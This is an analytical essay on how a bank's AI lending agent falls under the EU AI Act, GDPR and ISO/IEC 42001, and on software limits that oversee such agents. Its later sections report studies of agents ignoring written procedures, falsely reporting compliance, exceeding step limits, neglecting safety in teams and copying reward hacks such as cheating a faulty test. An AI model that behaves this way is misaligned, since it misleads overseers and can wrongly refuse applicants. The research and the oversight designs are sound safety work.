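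The main obstacle to using ISO/IEC 42001 as a standard in support of the Act is that it lets organisations choose their own controls. As adamleonsmith explains, such a standard may not let providers make arbitrary choices about controls. For example, the Act requires providers of high-risk AI to have a procedure for reporting serious incidents, so a provider can't use its own risk assessment to justify not having one.

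The two standards also have different aims. In the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, which iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces in part, quality means compliance with all the requirements that the Act places on providers. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation has much more say in what its management system should achieve. The draft still keeps the usual ISO definition of effectiveness, which measures an organisation against its own plans. It is stricter mainly about what must go into those plans, and has clauses on a strategy for regulatory compliance, changes to a system, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

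Article 17 requires the software company in the lending example to have a quality management system. If the company follows EN 18286, authorities must presume that it meets the parts of Article 17 that the standard covers. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything", but the presumption doesn't extend to Article 14, whose own standard is still a draft, or to the bank's duties under Article 26. The company would still have to show separately that a loan officer can oversee its model.

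A company with an ISO certificate can build on its existing management system. Under the draft, a provider need not maintain a separate quality management system, and an annex lists the correspondences with ISO/IEC 42001. The software company could keep its document control, internal audits and competence records, and add the legal duties that the ISO standard does not cover.

If the bank builds its own scoring model, it becomes a provider and Article 17 applies to it too. But under Article 17(4), as adopted in 2024, a financial institution that follows the internal governance rules in EU financial law automatically meets most of the duty to have a quality management system. It still needs three parts specific to AI: the risk management system, monitoring after the model goes into use, and a procedure for reporting serious incidents. Article 17(4) also requires banks to take harmonised standards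 into account, so a bank would be unwise to ignore EN 18286 altogether.

### Two impact assessments for one model

The clearest duplication is between the two laws that bind the bank, which each require an impact assessment. Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before the bank uses personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk, including systematic scoring that leads to loan decisions. Article 27 of the AI Act requires banks that use high-risk systems for credit scoring to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use.

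The two assessments overlap a good deal. Both describe what the bank is doing, who it could harm and what the bank will do to prevent that harm. The data protection assessment also covers whether the bank needs each kind of data, and the bank must seek advice from its data protection officer if it has one. The fundamental rights assessment adds how long and how often the bank will use the model, how people will oversee it, and what happens if something goes wrong, including how applicants can complain.

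Suppose the model uses applicants' postcodes. The data protection officer would normally ask whether the bank needs them. Someone assessing fundamental rights would ask whether postcodes stand in for ethnicity and lead to more refusals in some neighbourhoods. A good data protection assessment would cover both points, because the GDPR protects people's rights and freedoms generally. It might be less likely to cover the effect on an applicant's husband, who also loses the house if the bank refuses the application but whose data the bank never processed.

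*Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (Graux, Garstka and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Parliament's industry committee, finds that differences in scope, supervision and procedure between the two assessments create duplication and uncertainty. The bank may have to deal with the data protection authority about one assessment and the market surveillance authority about the other. The study also calls the two laws' transparency and logging obligations redundant. That is fair for much of their content, but the study does not address the conflict over how long to keep a log.

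For the short term, Graux and colleagues propose joint guidance from regulators and mutual recognition of assessments, so that work done for one law would count under the other. They would then consider modest amendments to streamline overlapping duties and, in the long run, consolidating the EU's digital laws.

The AI Act already reduces some of this duplication. Under Article 27(4), as adopted in 2024, if a data protection impact assessment already meets some of the requirements for the fundamental rights assessment, the second assessment complements the first. The bank can therefore write one description of its lending process, refer to it in both documents and add only what is missing. Unlike Article 27(4), mutual recognition could make a fundamental rights assessment count towards the GDPR and oblige one authority to accept another's view of whether the bank did the work properly.

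The July 2026 regulation amended many articles of the Act, so a bank that plans to rely on Article 17(4) or Article 27(4) should confirm the current wording. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the additions and deletions.

The study also describes a different solution for cybersecurity. A product that meets the requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, can be presumed to meet the AI Act's security requirements. But Graux and colleagues warn that the two laws align only partly, which leaves room for disagreement about what the presumption covers.

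### What an overlap percentage measures

Companies that sell compliance software and advice often express the overlap as a single percentage. Vanta puts the overlap in high-level requirements between ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act at around 40 to 50%. The Art of Service's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 covers 39.5% of EU AI Act* gives a more precise figure in its title. Both figures come from vendors with something to sell to companies worried about the gap between the standard and the Act.

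Modulos' *AI governance frameworks compared* (2024), from another vendor, gives enough detail to see how such numbers arise. Modulos broke each instrument into small tasks and counted 96 for ISO/IEC 42001, 128 for the AI Act and 86 for the NIST framework. ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act have 65 tasks in common, and 59 of those are also in the NIST framework. The percentage then depends on the denominator:

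| Shared tasks | Divided by | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 65 (ISO and AI Act) | 128 AI Act tasks | 51% |
| 65 (ISO and AI Act) | 96 ISO tasks | 68% |
| 59 (all three) | 86 NIST tasks | 69% |
| 59 (all three) | 96 ISO tasks | 61% |
| 59 (all three) | 128 AI Act tasks | 46% |
| 59 (all three) | 165 different tasks in total | 36% |

Modulos says "about 60%" of controls are common to all three, but this is true only of the ISO controls. Readers could also easily misread "68% of the ISO tasks are relevant to the AI Act" as "ISO covers 68% of the AI Act", which is wrong by 17 percentage points.

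The total of 165 requires correcting the published counts. Modulos lists 21 tasks as unique to the NIST framework, but its totals add up only if those 21 are shared by ISO and NIST, which leaves six unique to NIST.

The Art of Service has compared its controls for ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act in both directions. Evidence for ISO/IEC 42001 covers 17 of the 43 AI Act controls, or 39.5%. *EU AI Act covers 57.9% of ISO/IEC 42001:2023* reports that evidence for the Act covers 22 of the 38 ISO controls. The number of covered controls differs between the two directions because one broad control in one set can match several narrow ones in the other.

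The overlap percentage depends just as much on how finely the vendor divides the work. Suppose a law has ten duties and the bank has already met five of them, so the overlap is 50%. If the vendor splits each of the five finished duties into three tasks, the bank has completed 15 tasks out of 20, or 75%. If the vendor splits the unfinished duties instead, the bank has completed 5 out of 20, or 25%, though it has done the same work. Real schemes differ by more than this. Dhiman describes one for transport systems that merges the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act into 12 controls, while Modulos has 165 tasks.

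None of these percentages measures time. Modulos' *AI Governance Taxonomy* estimates that reusing the 65 shared tasks saves 50% of the time, which Modulos labels a "rough assumption". The estimate assumes that every task takes equally long. If the 65 shared tasks took two hours each, because most were policies and records, and the 63 new ones took 20 hours each, because they involved testing and redesigning a product, reuse would save 130 hours out of 1,390, or about 9%.

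Most of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as technical documentation and conformity assessment, apply to the provider. If the lending bank buys its model, it therefore learns very little about its own position from a claim that ISO/IEC 42001 covers half of those requirements. It would learn more from a list of its duties as a deployer that gives the existing evidence for each one and shows which duties have none.

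### What duplication costs and when repetition helps

Graux and colleagues argue that overlapping duties can deter companies from adopting AI and delay products, and that they may burden small European firms more than multinationals. This is plausible, since a large company can spread the cost of a compliance team over many products. The burden is harder to quantify, and Dhiman leaves that to future work, in which he would apply his taxonomy to real systems and compare the duplicated controls with those of an organisation that runs each programme separately.

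Suppose each of the bank's two impact assessments takes 40 hours, including 25 hours on material common to both. Writing that material once would save 25 hours. If properly reviewing 400 applications a day takes 100 hours, the saving equals a quarter of one day's review time. For this bank, duplicated paperwork is a nuisance but a small part of the work of oversight. It would matter more to a start-up with one compliance officer, because 25 hours is most of her week.

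Besides adding cost, duplicated records can do harm. If the bank describes the model in four documents, somebody has to update all four when the supplier releases a new version. Sooner or later, one will list a weakness the supplier has fixed or omit one it has introduced, and an officer might be trained from the outdated document.

Yet some repetition is worth paying for, provided the second assessment is independent. Suppose each assessor has a 30% chance of overlooking that the model was trained on few self-employed applicants. If two assessors work independently, the chance that both overlook this is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If the second copies the first assessment, the chance stays at 30%. Even if she copies only four times out of five and works independently otherwise, it is still about 26%, so the bank gains little by paying for the second assessment.

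Real assessors are never fully independent, since they read the same supplier documents and often sit in the same office. They may also try less hard if each expects the other to find the problem. The 9% is therefore the best case. The calculation still supports sharing the facts while keeping the judgments separate. The bank could maintain one description of the model, its data and its applicants. The data protection officer and a fair-lending specialist would each list the possible harms before seeing the other's list, then compare the two. The second list might take an extra half-day.

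The same reasoning applies to mutual recognition between regulators. If the financial supervisor accepts the factual part of an assessment that the data protection authority has already examined, the bank saves time and applicants lose little. But if the supervisor also accepts the conclusion that the model is fair, it will miss any mistake the data protection authority made in reaching that conclusion.

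## What the requirements leave uncovered, and what process limits can add

A bank could follow the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001, the AI Act and the GDPR in full, and its lending agent could still cause problems that none of them handles well. Five gaps matter most. Staff may put a general-purpose agent to a use that nobody has assessed. The bank must oversee software that only the supplier can change. The agent may act too fast or too often for anyone to review its actions. It may be unclear who is responsible when several agents share the work. Applicants have no say in how the bank designs its oversight.

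Limits on each step of the work don't fully close any of these gaps. They help most with the number of actions and least with the applicants' lack of a say. They help only if the agent stays within them.

### How reliably agents follow written procedures

Written instructions are a weak limit on what agents do. *HANDBOOK.md* (July 2026) gave agents company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages, then tested them on office tasks using 82 software tools. The best system passed 36.2% of trials, and most leading systems passed fewer than 25%. When agents failed, they typically let a more immediate request override the handbook, skipped checks, lost track of details or reported that they had complied when they hadn't.

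Strict grading explains part of this, because one mistake can fail a long task. An agent that meets each of 12 requirements 92% of the time will meet all 12 only 37% of the time. But a lender also needs an agent to meet every requirement on the same application.

Coding agents have the same problem. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), most leading agents wrote working code in 75% to 94% of runs, but on average agents broke 7.7 of the 22.6 project policies that applied. Even when the agents received the policies directly, the best model broke about 30% of them.

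Agents often break a rule after reading it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, built seven imaginary organisations and 97 tasks that an agent could finish only by breaking a rule. For example, the finance procedure might require two signatures before a payment when the payment tool shows only one. Nobody was available to grant an exception, so the right course was to stop and report. The average violation rates for 12 models were:

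| Where the rule appeared | Ordinary run | Agent under pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

In 98% of the violations in the bottom right cell, the agent had opened the rule's text before using the work tools. Lee and colleagues had an AI judge examine 98 such runs, and in 87 of them the agent had even written the rule down first.

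Under pressure to finish, GLM 5.3 broke 1% of the rules placed in documents, while gpt-oss-120b broke 90%. Lee and colleagues tested only open models, so the averages may not apply to the leading commercial ones. Still, a bank recreates the worst of the four conditions if it tells its agent to clear every application by Friday and puts the ban on unreviewed refusals on page 40 of a lending manual.

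### Limits that software enforces

The alternative is to have a separate program check each action before it happens. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) turned customer-service procedures into such checks. The program records what the agent has done. If the agent proposes a refund before anyone has approved it, the program blocks the refund and reports the missing step to the agent.

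They compared this with three other arrangements, on tasks that the procedures either permitted or forbade:

| Arrangement | Bank: permitted tasks completed | Bank: forbidden tasks blocked | Seven services: permitted tasks completed | Seven services: forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 70% | 65% | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the agent's instructions | 58% | 100% | 64% | 94% |
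| Second AI model judges each action | 42% | 100% | 24% | 98% |
| Software checks | 70% | 100% | 90% | 98% |

Written instructions worked well at stopping forbidden tasks, but they also made the agent refuse work it should have done. This got worse as procedures grew longer, and with ten or more constraints the agent completed only 18% of permitted tasks. With a weaker model, written instructions blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while the software checks still blocked 98%.

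The main experiment used Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model, and newer ones would probably follow the instructions better. Two of the three authors work for the company whose software the program was developed from. But other researchers have found similar results. In *Compile, Then Page*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) raised scores on bank procedures from 70.4 to 86.4 by rewriting the procedures as a kind of program, and to 92.8 by having software guide the agent through them, though weak models did worse with the guidance. In *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026), an agent told to stop after 30 rounds of work once ran for 67, while a similar agent with an enforced limit never exceeded it.

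Enforced limits therefore close much of the gap for actions that are too fast or too numerous to review, provided a program can test the rule. Xiao and colleagues' checks added about 0.14 seconds per task, or less than a minute of computing for the bank's 400 daily applications, compared with the 40 hours that officers would need to approve every action. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes a case in which simple checks improved both safety and task success, because they blocked actions that would have silently corrupted the records.

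The gap remains for actions that call for judgment. A program can confirm that a tax return is in the file, but not that the agent understood it. When Xiao and colleagues used their checks to find unsafe behaviour in recorded conversations, the cases the checks missed were errors of meaning, not of procedure. A bank could have another AI model watch for such errors, but according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

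Software can also enforce the order of the steps. Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, gave four models the same business procedures either all at once or one step at a time, releasing the next step only after the agent had reported on the last. In a task that involved verifying a company's details, when the models had the whole procedure at once, between 31% and 49% of each model's correct answers came from runs that bypassed it. With one step at a time, that share fell to between 0% and 8%. This matters to a bank because a correct guess leaves no evidence that anyone checked the company.

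This control cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much, and the three more capable models became 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points less accurate overall. In a video classification task with many branches, accuracy backed by the procedure fell by about 22 points on average because the agent couldn't look ahead. The compliance measure was also generous, since a run counted as following the procedure if the agent used at least half of the expected tools. When Schabert and Peters required all of them, two of the four models complied slightly less often when given one step at a time. They conclude that the method repairs "process errors, not judgement".

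### An agent whose use changes

Suppose the bank's staff have a general-purpose agent that summarises documents, and a branch manager asks it to rank 30 loan applicants by how likely they are to repay. Summarising documents is probably not a high-risk use under the AI Act, but credit scoring is. The bank might not notice the change, because its inventory still has one entry for the agent and nobody has installed anything new.

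Erpenbach, in *Board Oversight of AI*, an essay for company directors on a University of Oxford law blog, argues that process controls may not be enough because a system's role can change while its approval and paperwork stay in order. Staff may repurpose a summarising tool to rank or screen. A supplier's routine update may alter the system's behaviour without triggering a new review. People may also defer to a tool until its advice in practice becomes the decision.

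She proposes a "functional continuity review", in which a company periodically checks that the system still shapes the same decision, with the same risk and under the same duty, as when the company approved it. Boards would treat major updates, changes of supplier and new connections to other software as possible reasons to reopen the approval, and would also ask who now relies on the system.

Erpenbach mostly uses "process controls" to mean governance procedures, such as model inventories and approval workflows, but her argument is still a good test of limits on an agent's steps. Defenders of such limits can answer two of her three cases.

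To limit repurposing, the bank can give agents access to loan files only within the lending process, where the frame defines what they may do. The manager's request would then fail, unless he copied the files himself. To catch updates, the frame can specify the approved version of the model and hold all applications if the version changes. A supplier might change a model without renaming it, so the bank could also run 100 stored applications every night and compare the results with earlier ones. If an update changed the outcome in 5% of cases, the chance that all 100 results stayed the same would be less than 1%. Someone would have to examine the differences, because agents' results can also vary between runs without an update.

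Defenders have no good answer to the third case. If the loan officer stops reading the files, the frame will still record that she approved every refusal. Counting her overrides can raise suspicion, but someone has to follow it up, and Erpenbach wants that kind of review. She would keep process controls, which she calls "the backbone of responsible AI use". Her essay has no data, so it's unclear how often a system's role changes without anyone noticing.

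### Faults that only the supplier can fix

A bank that finds its AI agent misreading tax returns cannot retrain the model. *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI supplier knows more about how the system works and how it was first trained, while the financial company using it knows more about its inputs and outputs.

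Process limits can keep the agent away from work it does badly. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026) tested ten agents on scanned financial records. The agents failed most often because they misread digits, usually confusing an 8 with a 6 or a 9. These errors affected 7% of answers on clear scans and 56% on very blurry ones.

These rates come from searches through an archive, so the rates for a single payslip are probably lower. But if they applied to the bank, and 5% of its scans were very blurry and the rest clear, a rule that sent every very blurry one to a person would remove about 30% of the misreadings. The other 70% would remain until the supplier improved the model.

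Step-by-step records also help the bank work out who has to fix a fault. In one of Schabert and Peters's pilot runs, the records showed that the agent went wrong at one step because the procedure listed two outcomes in the wrong order. Reordering them reduced the accuracy loss from 14 points to 4. The bank could make this kind of repair itself. If the records showed instead that the agent had copied the wrong figure from a clear scan, the bank would have evidence to send to the supplier, but it would still need a contract obliging the supplier to act.

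### Work divided among several agents

A team of agents can be less careful than one agent working alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) had single Claude agents and teams of nine build the same software. In each team, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The researchers had made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings.

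Most teams favoured safety less than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. Yet in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model had the smallest gap, 3 points. A bank therefore can't assume that a more capable model will make a safer team, or that a team that did well on one task will do well on another.

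Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap between single agents and teams to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program and less likely to try to fix harm they noticed. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task. In the news task, they consistently explained part of it for only one model.

Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The best remedy was to have the manager agent write a safety specification for the whole system and appoint one coding agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the work. Appointing a lead without a specification was the next most reliable remedy in the sepsis task, and the specification alone had a smaller and less consistent effect. All the teams used Claude models, so other companies' agents may behave differently.

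These results suggest a drawback of process limits. A bank that confines each agent to its own step limits the damage if one of them goes wrong, but it also gives every agent a reason to ignore problems elsewhere. A safety lead that could change anything would bring back the risk that the limits were meant to reduce. The bank could compromise by letting one agent read the whole file and halt an application, but not approve or alter anything. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test that role, but a variant in which coding agents had to report safety concerns to the manager did not reliably close the gap. An agent that can only halt an application may therefore be less effective than one that can fix the problem itself.

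Agents can also learn to cheat from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents' programming problems included a faulty test that correct code would fail, and their instructions forbade cheating to pass it. Among agents using one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when working alone, and 94% cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted.

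Rejecting cheats was not enough to stop cheating from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw the cheats in the team's records then cheated, even though nearly all the cheats were labelled as rejected. Warnings from honest agents worked better, holding the cheating rate in networks of 256 agents to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. The choice of model also mattered, since Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

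The lending frame could also contain a faulty test. Suppose the program that checks for complete files requires a payslip, which self-employed applicants don't have. An agent might upload the tax return a second time and label it a payslip. Other agents that can read that file might copy the trick, even if the program blocked it. The bank should correct the check and keep blocked attempts out of the records that agents share. It could also start a fresh agent for each application, because in Vaid's experiments the effect on a new problem largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first one's notes. Vaid tested only programming problems, so it's uncertain how far this applies to lending.

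Agents that each follow every rule can still break a policy together. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from insurance, where a manager must see any account with more than $250,000 in past losses. One agent adds up $210,000 in losses from the first document, and the account passes the check. Another agent then adds a $75,000 claim from a later document, which brings the total to $285,000 after the check has already run.

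In another of their examples, a submission contains five facts that matter, such as pending litigation. Each agent summarises the previous agent's summary and drops a detail or two. By the time the human underwriter carefully reads the file and approves the account, only one of the five facts is left. More training would not have helped her. Kurady and colleagues would repeat the check on the final total in the first example and go back to the original documents in this one. Their examples are invented and don't measure how often such failures happen.

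Process limits therefore narrow this gap only if some of them cover the whole process. The bank would need to check the complete file when an officer releases a refusal, show her the original documents, and make one person responsible for the result.

### Applicants' say in the design

An applicant may be able to appeal a refusal, but she has no say in what officers look at, how long they spend on a file or which mistakes the bank treats as serious. Process limits do little to change this, because the bank sets them itself.

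Allison-Hope and colleagues suggest borrowing from fields that have dealt with affected people for longer. They would use international human rights as a checklist of possible harms, along with two standards for business conduct, the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises. Under the UN principles, the severity of a harm depends on how many people it affects, how grave it is and whether it can be put right. A wrongly refused loan might cost the bank a few hundred euros in lost interest, but the applicant could lose the house she was about to buy, and a later loan offer wouldn't get it back.

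Under these principles, a company also may not offset harms with benefits. Faster approvals for 300 applicants would not excuse wrongful refusals for five self-employed ones. Allison-Hope and colleagues want companies to consult affected people, keep complaint channels open to learn about risks, and be willing to abandon a product. They also warn that closely regulated consultation can become a formality detached from decisions.

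The paper's evidence is mostly professional experience. The authors chose their ten insights by asking what advice experts find themselves repeating, and they don't compare outcomes at companies that followed it. Four of the five authors wrote the paper while at Google, which would benefit from lighter rules on consultation. The OECD's 2026 guidance on responsible AI already puts part of the proposal in place by applying the OECD's business-conduct standards to AI.

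Defenders of process limits could reply that a frame gives applicants something specific to discuss. Self-employed customers may have little to say about "AI oversight", but they could tell the bank which documents they can provide and how long they need to find them. The bank would still have to invite them and be willing to change the rules.

A frame can also include a way for applicants to correct mistakes. *Distance from the Truth* (2026), a paper on checking business customers, proposes a correction process with an accountable reviewer and a target for resolving cases. Staff would add new evidence to the original decision instead of overwriting it, so that nobody could later make that decision look better supported than it was. This process would give applicants a remedy but no say in the rules.

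### One misread tax return under four approaches

Suppose a self-employed carpenter applies for a loan and sends a scan of her tax return. It shows a profit of €84,000, but the lending agent misreads it as €64,000. The model scores the wrong figure correctly, and every step looks normal when the agent proposes a refusal.

Referring uncertain cases to a person might not help the applicant. *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (2026) describes a system meant to decide the easiest insurance applications with high confidence and refer the others. If the agent is confident about the €64,000, it may treat her application as an easy refusal and not refer it.

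To compare the approaches, suppose the bank refuses 100 applicants a day and two of those refusals result from misread figures. Over a quarter of 60 working days, that makes 120 wrongful refusals. Suppose also that an officer who reviews a file notices 40% of misread figures, and that half of them contradict another record that software can check. The other assumptions are in the table:

| Approach | How the bank might find the error | Wrongful refusals caught, out of 120 |
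|---|---|---|
| Governance programme | Staff recheck a random 150 refusals each quarter against the original documents and find every error in them | 3 |
| Assigned overseer | An officer watches a screen and opens one refusal in ten | 5 |
| Reviewer on appeal | One in 20 wrongly refused applicants appeals, and the reviewer always finds the error | 6 |
| Frame with approval points | Software compares the tax return with other records, and an officer reviews every refusal before it goes out | 84 |

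On these assumptions the frame does much better, but mainly because it requires an officer to review every refusal, which takes 25 hours of staff time a day at 15 minutes each. An overseer with the same time would catch 48 of the 120 without the frame, so the software comparison accounts for the other 36 that the frame catches. The frame's limits on what the agent may do catch none of the 120, because the agent was allowed to read the tax return and did so.

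The comparison has to use a separate record, such as payments into the applicant's bank account. Asking a second agent to read the same scan would be a weaker check, because agents can make the same mistakes. In *TreasuryQA Bench*, 62% of agents' wrong numbers were also given by another agent.

People are probably better suited to this check than to predicting repayment. In *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), three people answered questions about documents less accurately than AI agents on average, but they didn't make the mistakes agents made when reading the PDFs. The officer needs to see the scan to make this check. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends showing reviewers the extracted figure, the part of the image it came from and the result of any consistency check. It also recommends recording whether a reviewer corrected an error, accepted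 one, changed a correct figure or passed on an unclear case. The bank could use these records to replace the assumed 40% with its own figure.

The low number for the governance programme is a little misleading. A sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one misread figure, and the programme can then take the problem to the supplier and prevent later errors.

The carpenter can check the income figure most easily, since she knows what she earned. On appeal she can point out the error, but only if the refusal letter states the income the bank used. The bank could also add a step to the frame that requires the agent to show her the €64,000 and wait for her to confirm or correct it before requesting a score. Some applicants would claim more than they earned, so an officer should compare any correction with the scan.

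### Whether a frame alone could meet Article 14

A set of automatic limits that ran without people would almost certainly fail to meet Article 14 of the AI Act, even if it prevented more harm than a human overseer, because the article requires oversight by people.

A frame with approval points comes much closer to meeting the article's requirements. If an officer must release each refusal, she can override the agent, and a halt command that freezes every application lets her stop it safely. But the article also requires that she be able to interpret the agent's output, and neither measure helps with that. The officer handling the carpenter's application could have a working release button and still have no way of knowing that the €64,000 came from a smudged 8.

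The design duties fall on the supplier, so a bank does not fulfill them by adding its own limits to a purchased agent.

The frame is probably most useful legally for showing that oversight is proportionate. A bank could argue that nobody needs to watch the agent collect payslips, because software limits which sources it can use, and that officers should spend their time on refusals instead. No authority has had to decide whether to accept such an argument for a lending agent, because the duties for credit scoring don't apply yet.
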